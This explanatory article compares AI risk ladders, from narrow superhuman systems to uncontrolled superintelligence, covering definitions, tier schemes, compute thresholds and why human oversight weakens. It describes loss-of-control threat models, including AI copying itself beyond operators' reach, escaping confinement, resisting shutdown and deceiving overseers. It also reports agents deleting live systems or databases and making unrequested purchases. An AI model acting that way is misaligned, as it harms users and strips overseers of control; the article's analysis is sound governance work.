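# The AI risk ladder from narrow superhuman systems to uncontrolled superintelligence

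## What do "narrow superhuman AI", "AGI", "superintelligence" and "loss of control" mean?

An AI risk ladder ranks artificial intelligence systems in tiers of increasing danger. The lowest tier is narrow superhuman systems, which outperform the best people at one task and can do little else. The next is artificial general intelligence (AGI) without safeguards, meaning a machine that is about as capable as a typical person at most mental work, with nothing reliable to prevent harmful use or behaviour. The highest is a superintelligence that nobody controls. Several such rankings exist, and the boundaries between tiers differ among them.

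People who argue from a risk ladder usually hold that danger rises from tier to tier and that the top tier is reachable. To reach it, machines would have to become far more capable than people, and people would have to lose control of them. The two are easily confused, but a very capable machine might stay under control, and people might lose control of something to a fairly modest machine. How strong the case looks depends a good deal on what its terms mean, and researchers do not agree on them.

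### Narrow systems, general systems and autonomy

A narrow superhuman system outperforms the best people at one task, or a small set of tasks, and has almost no other use. For example, a chess app on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion but cannot write a shopping list. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists information retrieval, process optimisation and complex calculation as fields where machines have outdone people for decades without anyone calling the result AGI. Better-known recent examples are AlphaGo, which defeated leading players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

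Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, grades generality on five levels. An agent at the first level has mastered one specialty, such as a single game, and cannot apply its skill even to closely related domains. An agent at the fifth can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fall in between. The same model can draft a letter of complaint, explain a tax form and find the error in a spreadsheet.

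Autonomy is a separate quality, the ability to carry out many-step tasks without significant human supervision. For example, when a programmer describes a fault to a coding agent, the agent reads the files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy but hardly any generality, while a chatbot that answers one question at a time has some generality but hardly any autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts autonomy and generality as parts of agency, along with efficacy and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. It also cites Anthony Aguirre, who sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

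Safeguards are measures that prevent harmful use or behaviour, or limit the damage. Some are built into the model, such as a trained refusal to help make a poison. Others are outside it, such as laws or a monitor that blocks an agent's suspicious commands. "AGI without safeguards" therefore describes a system's circumstances as well as the system itself. If someone removes a general model's refusals and runs it without a monitor, it moves to a more dangerous tier even though its abilities are unchanged.

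### AGI and the trouble with "human level"

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "AGI" for a system that reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to measure how far models are from AGI. It splits human cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard map of mental abilities in psychology, and scores models on each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% overall and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Those totals are dated now that newer models have replaced both, but the variation across domains is more informative, with both models scoring close to zero on storing long-term memories. Developers often work around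 such a gap, for instance by letting a model look up documents it cannot remember, and *A Definition of AGI* warns that these workarounds can create a brittle illusion of general ability.

Researchers call such profiles "jagged". As examples of very strong abilities, Genewein and colleagues list work that AI systems have done at high cost: a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time; a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers; and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Yet CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an assessment that drew on more than 100 independent experts, notes that systems that solve advanced problems still fail at some simpler ones.

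The unevenness also appears where one would expect steady improvement. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings that larger models may do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, that extra reasoning steps can lower accuracy, and that performance can collapse as problems get harder.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers an explanation. People have uneven abilities too, but they compensate. A student who gets a D after putting off studying, for example, works harder for the next exam. This takes metacognition, the ability to notice and correct one's own thinking, and the paper argues that models lack much of it. It says they also lack common sense and the ability to update their knowledge or come up with novel explanations, though the proofs just mentioned already cast doubt on the last of these. A more durable point is that machines do not produce answers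 the way people do, so success on one task is a poor guide to the next, and human intuition about where a system will break down is often wrong.

All this makes "human level" hard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives two reasons not to define AGI by it. First, people differ so much by education, culture, age and available tools that there is no single human level to match. Second, even a representative person would not be a standard of generality, because people routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes to stop using humans as the standard altogether. It regards human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution happened to favour, and proposes to judge machines by how quickly and efficiently they acquire important new skills.

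These objections count against any sharp threshold, but they do less damage to a rough comparison, which is all Genewein and colleagues intend the term to provide. The objections also matter for the ladder. If AGI arrives when a system reaches the median on *most* tasks, the date depends on its weaker abilities, and by then its stronger ones will be far past human level. Genewein and colleagues accept that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. So there may never be a moment when machines are simply as capable as people, and a system could pose a danger typical of a higher tier in one field without qualifying for that tier overall.

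### Superintelligence

Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

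Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, comparing AI with the groups that Bostrom excluded. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a year or less. It would have to do so on almost any problem, so AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify.

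The definition specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a bar set by human performance would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first and giving it the task. The old technology and ten-year limit rule this out. The definition compares the machine with groups because one ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it is unclear whether to count those as one mind or many. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would have no role left.

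Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets a much lower bar than the DeepMind one. A machine that surpassed every individual in every field, but could not outdo a whole research discipline, would be a superintelligence for Bostrom but not for Genewein and colleagues. They accept that a system that only matched experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it would fall below their own bar. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive may therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they may be based on different definitions.

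Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has also had a much looser meaning in the United States. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as a replacement of the old term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition from the existing statute on AI. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, which would include a film recommender on a streaming site.

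The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new term for models that have reached or are close to real superintelligence. The term "Super Intelligence" in a federal document therefore does not mean that a machine of the kind Bostrom described exists.

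### Loss of control, and how it differs from misalignment

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts and backed by over 30 countries and international organisations, defines loss of control differently in its 2025 and 2026 editions. In the 2025 definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers describes loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even temporarily.

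The choice of definition affects whether a real incident counts as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's cloud division gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. One could argue that the operators briefly failed to direct the system reliably, which is the concern of the European text. The incident falls far short of the International AI Safety Report's standard. That stricter standard suits the top of a risk ladder, where the concern is a superintelligence that engineers cannot quickly bring back under control.

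Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition focuses on people rather than the machine, so a society could keep its AI systems obedient and still lack control because it fails to get what it wants. Control in this sense comes in degrees, one group can have it while another has lost it, and AI far below superintelligence can reduce it. The definition is so broad that it includes many ordinary failures. But it exposes a gap in the usual argument, which often assumes that losing control of an AI system means losing control of what people care about, without showing how the first leads to the second.

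Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, for example by copying themselves to a server that their operators cannot reach. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions because competitors do so, or because the results have been good, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety, describe how this might begin. As an agent proves useful, its operators check its output less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually give it authority that they never meant to give. They add that nobody has yet confirmed a real-world case of loss of control, so their account describes only a mechanism and its early signs.

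Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend, whereas control is about what people can still do. Uuk and colleagues argue that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable because it does what its developers want, including stopping when they want it to. A misaligned system may still be contained by measures around it. For example, an agent with bad aims has few ways to act on them if it has no network connection and no passwords. They caution that whether such measures are enough depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would be enough for a highly capable one.

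Whether a system is under control also depends on who is trying to control it. A chatbot that refuses a user's request because of its training is under its developer's control but not the user's. The claim that alignment is sufficient for control fits active loss of control best, which is the only form that Uuk and colleagues set out to assess. If people stop checking a system because it behaves well, they can lose the ability to oversee it even though its aims are still what its developers intended.

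## Which risk ladders have been proposed, and how do they sort AI systems?

Some AI risk ladders rank systems, either by the properties a system combines or by how well it performs compared with people. Others rank the disasters that AI might cause. The same system can therefore rank high on one ladder and low on another.

### Counting dangerous properties

The easiest ladder to apply comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building AGI. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes binding safety rules and sorts AI systems into five tiers, numbered 0 to 4. A regulator assigns tiers 0 to 3 by counting how many of three properties a system is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

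Autonomy and generality have their usual meanings here. Driverless cars and financial trading bots are strong in autonomy, but GPT-4 is not. It is strong in generality, unlike AlphaFold and driverless cars. A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was new when the proposal came out, meet this standard, but GPT-4 does not. An AGI in this scheme is strong in all three, so it must match experts, whereas many definitions require it to match only a typical person.

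The tier determines what a developer has to do:

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, who try to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
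| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specification, including controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The institute models Tier 2 on nuclear power, where American regulators want a study showing that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. For Tier 3, the developer must prove mathematically that the system is controllable, including that it will never resist being switched off. Nobody can do this for today's large neural networks, and the institute writes of AGI that "we have no idea how to control it". It hopes that AI will learn to write software that people can verify, which could then replace the networks. Until then, Tier 3 effectively bans AGI built with current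 methods.

The institute wants that outcome. Its proposal argues that AGI is unnecessary, uncontrollable and avoidable, and that specialised tools can deliver almost all the benefits. Its co-founder Aguirre (2025) makes the same case at length in *Keep the Future Human* and calls for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He also explains the reasoning behind the count. Current systems may be capable but narrow, general but dependent on constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. People combine capability, generality and autonomy, and a machine that did so could replace them. The institute's opposition to AGI helps to explain why the requirements become close to impossible exactly at AGI, though it does not make the ladder wrong.

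A bigger weakness is that counting treats the three properties as interchangeable. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. The count therefore puts MuZero in Tier 2 alongside o3, though it is hard to believe that the two systems need the same proof of safety.

### Measuring performance against people

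*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a finer scale that grades performance from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5. An "Emerging" system (Level 1) equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system (Level 2) reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one (Level 3) at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (Level 4) at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

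Each level has a narrow and a general version. A narrow system's level depends on its performance at its own task. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, is at Level 4 and AlphaFold is at Level 5. A general system's level is the minimum it achieves over *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which put them at Level 1 overall. A general system at Level 5 is a superintelligence. It only has to outdo every individual, so this standard is close to Bostrom's and well below that of Genewein and colleagues, who use teams of experts as the comparison.

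The paper doesn't define "most tasks". Its authors expect the required share to be very high but short of 100%, and they don't propose a way to measure it. Two careful people could therefore put the same chatbot at different levels.

The DeepMind scale sorts AI by autonomy into six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. It describes how people have chosen to work with a system, whereas the Future of Life Institute considers what the system can do unsupervised. Greater capability makes greater autonomy possible, but a designer can still keep a very capable system as a tool. Each level has typical risks. People who use AI as a tool may lose their own skills, and people who consult it may trust it too much. A fully autonomous agent brings the risks of misalignment and concentrated power.

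Morris and colleagues designed the levels to measure progress, and danger does not simply rise with them. They think most of the risk below Expert comes from what people do with AI. At Expert, they expect mass job losses, but also fewer of the plain mistakes that make weaker systems risky. They expect extreme risks mostly at the two highest general levels, where a system might deceive its operators. The order in which a system acquires skills also matters, because one that masters chemical engineering before it has sound ethical judgement could be more dangerous than its overall level suggests.

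### Ranking disasters instead of systems

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the disaster. It covers only disasters that would end civilisation or kill everyone.

The power scale has three stages. Narrow AI includes game-playing programs, driverless cars and military drones. Young AI is more capable than most people but not yet superintelligent, and it has begun to improve itself. Mature AI has taken over the world. The causes of disaster include human error, terrorism, companies that take safety risks for profit, AI with the wrong goals, and conflict between several AIs. Combining the stages and causes gives a grid of possible disasters. With narrow AI, an operator's error might wreck critical infrastructure, or terrorists might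 use a system to develop a biological weapon. A young AI confined by its creators might cause a catastrophe in order to escape. A mature AI told to maximise happiness might fill the universe with smiley faces.

Turchin and Denkenberger's stages mix what an AI can do with what it has already done. They divide young AI according to whether it has turned on its creators, whether its creators still have it confined, and whether it has escaped and is hiding, so two identical systems could belong to different classes. They expect danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power, and then to decline, partly because the takeover has already happened by then and no longer counts as a future risk. Even the lowest stage is dangerous, because narrow AI can already end civilisation in this scheme.

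Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, rank degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

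To place researchers' fears on this scale, they read 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded. The other four ended in extinction, which they estimated would cost roughly $550 trillion. Even the least damaging of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, some twenty times the dividing line. They infer that researchers who write about loss of control do not have minor failures in mind, so they do not count deviations as loss of control.

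Real incidents so far are deviations by this standard. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud division would probably also count as a deviation, unless the losses were far larger than anyone has suggested.

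Money is a crude measure, as the authors acknowledge. They use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the estimate cannot show where the two differ. A program that copied itself everywhere and proved impossible to remove, but did little damage, would be highly persistent but not severe. The authors also leave out the gradual disempowerment of people because its outcome is too uncertain. That excludes much of passive loss of control, so the ranking mainly covers events sudden enough for their damage to be estimated in dollars.

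### Five systems on three ladders

The table shows how far the schemes diverge on five examples: AlphaFold, a driverless car, GPT-4, a frontier agent of late 2026 and a hypothetical superintelligence. It gives each one's tier in the institute's scheme, its level in the DeepMind scheme and its stage in Turchin and Denkenberger's. The agent might be Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, working alone on a long task with access to a computer. The authors gave some or all of the grades for AlphaFold, the car and the GPT-4 generation of chatbots. The other grades follow from the schemes' definitions.

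| System | Risk tier (0–4) | Level of AGI (0–5) | Stage of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 1 | 5, narrow | Narrow |
| Driverless car | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5, narrow | Narrow |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1, general | Narrow, for want of a better place |
| Frontier agent, late 2026 | 3 | 1 or 2, general | Narrow, or the start of young |
| Superintelligence | 3, or 4 if it exceeds the compute limits | 5, general | Mature if it has taken over; otherwise unclear |

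The Apollo ranking has no column because it applies to events rather than AI systems. Neither AlphaFold nor a superintelligence that does what it is told has a degree of loss of control. The same frontier agent would cause a deviation if it wiped a database, and bounded loss of control if it shut down a country's hospitals and resisted removal.

The institute's scheme puts both AlphaFold and GPT-4 in Tier 1 because each is strong in exactly one property. The DeepMind scheme gives AlphaFold the highest performance level and GPT-4 the lowest level above zero. Neither classification is much help in judging which system is more dangerous. The schemes also differ on AlphaFold's autonomy. The institute considers it low because AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape and stops. In the DeepMind scheme, Morris and colleagues give protein-folding research as an example of the second-highest degree of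 autonomy, in which the AI drives the work and a person guides it.

A driverless car can move into a higher risk tier by becoming a safer driver. It is autonomous but not general, so its tier depends on whether it drives as well as an expert. If it does, it moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and its maker must register it and estimate its risk of major harm as a number. The institute's count does not measure scale of use, which could reasonably justify the higher tier, since a good driverless car will be on far more roads than a bad one and its rare failures will therefore matter more. Turchin and Denkenberger avoid this problem because they exclude car accidents as too small.

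The widest gap concerns the frontier agent. It works through many-step tasks unsupervised, is at least as general as GPT-4, and is more capable than o3, which already passed the institute's test for intelligence. Meeting these three criteria puts it in Tier 3. By the institute's definition, AGI already exists, and its developers are selling it without the formal proof that Tier 3 requires.

On the DeepMind scale, the same agent is at most Level 2. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists in *Our latest work* a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard for an employee. This result makes Level 3 hard to defend, but it doesn't rule out Level 2, because a research institute may well expect more of its staff than the median skilled adult could deliver.

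The two grades differ because they treat uneven ability differently. Future of Life Institute staff would look for expert performance over a broad range of tasks, while Morris and colleagues set a minimum that a system must reach on nearly all tasks. Present models perform very well on a broad range of tasks but badly on others, so they pass the first test and fail the second. Their strengths often matter more for estimating danger, because an attacker who wants help with one task does not care what else the model gets wrong. Their weaknesses also matter when judging whether a system could run a long operation without people.

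Companies also already let agents work alone well below the Exceptional level, the lowest at which Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical. These agents may not strictly count as fully autonomous, because the definition assumes that the AI acts as people intend and consults them when necessary. An agent that deletes a live system on its own initiative meets neither condition.

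Some of the disagreement comes from forcing different kinds of danger into one order. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) instead describes each of six risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing, and whether one agent or several are involved. Such a profile points to remedies, which a tier number cannot do. For example, checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist who wants to build a weapon, but it does nothing about an accident. But regulators need a cut-off to decide when a rule begins to apply, and a profile doesn't give them one.

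### Compute as a tier boundary

Tier 4 of the institute's ladder is defined by computing power, or compute, whereas the lower tiers are defined by a system's characteristics. A system falls into Tier 4 if it takes more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train or performs more than 10²⁰ per second in use. Compute is a stand-in for capability, and it is practical because a regulator can check a planned training run before it starts, whereas capability can't be tested until there is a system to test. Aguirre adds that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which would make a cap enforceable. He wants the training cap to keep AI from becoming too powerful and the cap on use to keep it from operating too fast.

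Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but to impose duties rather than prohibitions. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), the threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

No model is publicly known to exceed the institute's training limit of 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or half the limit, compared with 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Developers usually keep these figures secret. When Epoch AI has to infer compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at half the limit could actually exceed it. Outsiders' guesses for the largest models of 2026 reach about 10²⁷, so a developer may already have exceeded the limit without disclosing it.

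If the past trend had continued, training runs would have passed this threshold by now. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, and Grok 4 was only one doubling short in mid-2025. But the compute used in the largest known training run has hardly increased since Grok 3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of chips and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. In the same article, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips.

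The limit on use is harder to interpret because the institute's table does not specify whether it applies to one copy of a model or to all copies together. The limit equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the industry's usual unit of comparison, each of which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, about fifteen times the limit, but a data centre runs many models and many separate copies of each, so this does not show that any one system exceeds the limit. No single copy comes close, though some popular models may already exceed the limit if all their copies are counted. The distinction would matter most for a superintelligence made up of millions of cooperating copies.

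Better algorithms cause more trouble for a compute limit than secrecy does. What a developer gets out of training depends on effective compute, the computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that a cap holds computing power at 10²⁷ operations while efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the most that anyone can legally train is

10²⁷ × *g*ᵗ

in today's terms. If efficiency triples every year, a developer under the cap could after two years train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁷ operations today. Put the other way round, a model that needs the full 10²⁷ today would then need only about 1.1 × 10²⁶. To keep capability where it was, regulators would have to cut the cap to a third each year. The institute's proposal provides only for an international agreement to lift it.

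Recent evidence suggests that this problem already exists. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is under a tenth of the institute's limit. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that he credits many recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on them. He also argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own misses capable models and left the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead, although it expects this threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

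In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the figures, Vladimir Nesov points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Even if they did, backslashN worries about plans for international agreements that would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, on the theory that inspectors can watch every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders assumed, clusters too small for anyone to watch may soon be big enough to exploit those algorithms.

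Lowering the threshold also causes problems, because a compute threshold can catch a large but fairly harmless system and miss a narrow superhuman one. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations, including video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which nobody would call AGI. The same search found no biology or game-playing model that large. A video generator that used enough compute would be in Tier 4, above every AGI that stayed under the cap.

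The ladder fails to rank the most capable systems properly, because it can put a superintelligence in the same tier as a system that only matches human experts. This may not be a serious problem for the institute's purposes. A superintelligence trained with 10²⁶ operations would still be strong in all three properties, so it would be in Tier 3 and need a formal proof before anyone could deploy it. The compute cap is an extra barrier for the largest projects.

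### What a tier needs in order to be usable

In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on the conclusions of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its two main requirements are that a tier should represent an amount of expected harm and come with responses fixed in advance.

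Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the memo's illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first or a 5% chance of the second might be too much. The risk depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. A model that can help to make a pathogen poses little risk if no dangerous people have access to it, and much more if a hostile group has the skill to use it and a way to get around its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues therefore want estimates of attackers' abilities alongside tests of the model, and they suggest that governments are better placed than companies to provide those estimates.

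Fixing the responses early forces a developer to decide what it will not accept before it has a finished product and a launch date. The response might be tighter security, a refusal to answer certain questions, or a halt to development. Under the memo's proposal, regulators could either set a limit on risk and let companies find the cheapest way to stay under it, or require particular measures whatever the cost. A risk limit is more flexible, but it only works if someone can measure how much each safeguard reduces the risk. An extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer has added, if attackers can remove them.

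Because measurements will often be wrong, the memo recommends safety margins that place borderline systems in the higher tier, with wider margins at higher tiers. It also recommends that developers classify a system repeatedly. They can forecast its tier before training from compute, data and design, then correct the forecast with tests during and after training. After release, a new way of bypassing safeguards can still move a model to a higher tier. A compute threshold is reasonable for the first forecast, but in Tier 4 of the institute's ladder it settles the classification.

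None of the four schemes estimates expected harm. The institute specifies its responses in great detail but sorts systems by counting their properties. Morris and colleagues grade ability and prescribe no response. Turchin and Denkenberger describe disasters and leave their probabilities to later work, and Stix and colleagues estimate how much damage scenarios would do but not how likely they are. The schemes therefore rank capability or severity, not risk in the memo's sense.

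Closing that gap will be hardest at the top of the ladder. Cyberattacks have a long record of incidents, and in their memo Caputo and colleagues expect small AI-assisted attacks to give warning before large ones. Loss of control has no comparable record, and its possible outcomes vary so much that they doubt anyone can yet estimate its severity. Where a risk can't be quantified, they suggest defining the highest tier by a harmful scenario that has fully occurred and the lower tiers by its partial occurrence. If a regulator used this method for loss of control, it would learn that a system belonged in the top tier only after control was lost, unless someone had already shown which early signs lead there.

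## Why would danger rise from one tier to the next?

None of these ladders measures expected harm, so the claim that danger rises with each tier needs a separate argument. The usual one is that generality, autonomy and skill each make a system harder to keep safe, and that copying and speed make each of these problems worse.

### How the danger builds up

More can go wrong with a more general system. Aguirre distinguishes a system's scope (the fields it works in), its behaviour (the kinds of things it does) and its results. A chess program's results are unpredictable, since anyone who could foresee its moves could also beat it, but its scope and behaviour are predictable because it only plays chess. With a general model, all three are unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it gained many abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw. Testers therefore can't list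 most of the ways a general model might fail, as they could for a chess program.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an additional ability might help to detect errors in one setting and support harmful use in another. This makes a general system harder to assess, but not necessarily more dangerous.

Autonomy removes the person who would have caught mistakes, and small error rates add up over a long task. As Aguirre notes, a 20-step job in which each step is 97% reliable comes out right only about half the time, because 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54. If a person checked every step and caught nine errors in ten (an invented figure), the error rate per step would fall from 3% to 0.3%, and the job would succeed 94% of the time.

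Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically restore human control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that approval is a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to step in and some means of changing the outcome.

When a system is more skilled than its overseer, the overseer loses usable evidence about its work. If the reviewer in the example understands so little of the work that he catches only one error in ten, the job succeeds 58% of the time, hardly better than with no reviewer. However, a more skilled system also makes fewer errors. If it went wrong on only 0.3% of steps, the job would succeed about 95% of the time even with the poor reviewer. Skill therefore makes the remaining failures harder to see without making failures more common, and the overseer has to take it on trust that they are rare. These figures also cover only accidental errors.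 A system working against its overseers would act where they were least likely to look.

Copying and speed multiply these dangers. Developers can copy a trained system together with everything it has learned, and Aguirre adds that they can make it faster by giving it more computing power. If 10,000 copies each did the 20-step job without review, about 4,600 would fail, compared with about 600 under the good reviewer. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that systems built on the same model may share its weaknesses, so one unusual input could make thousands of copies fail on the same afternoon. A country can cope much more easily with one hospital losing its records each week than with every hospital losing them at once.

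Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He imagines a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than he does. In his eight-hour day, they each get through 800 hours of work, or 20 ordinary weeks. When he reads in the evening about decisions his staff made that morning, those decisions are already months old for them.

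Aguirre's central claim is that the most acute danger lies in the combination of all three properties. Systems with two of them are riskier than those with one, but he expects people to be able to manage them with a major effort. Adding the last property might matter so much because a system missing any of the three has a built-in limit, which a system with all three lacks. For example, a driverless car acts alone but can't open a bank account. A chatbot can explain how to open one but waits for somebody to act on the explanation, and a clumsy general agent tries to open one but fills in the form incorrectly.

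Still, some systems are dangerous without combining all three of Aguirre's properties. Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. A terrorist who used it would supply the autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress access, which Aguirre's properties leave out. A model that can make payments poses a quite different risk from the same model in an isolated test environment.

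### Severity and likelihood

Suppose the argument is right and systems in higher tiers can do worse things. Their expected harm might still be lower, because those things might also be much less likely to happen. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and severity *sᵢ*, then

expected harm = Σ *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

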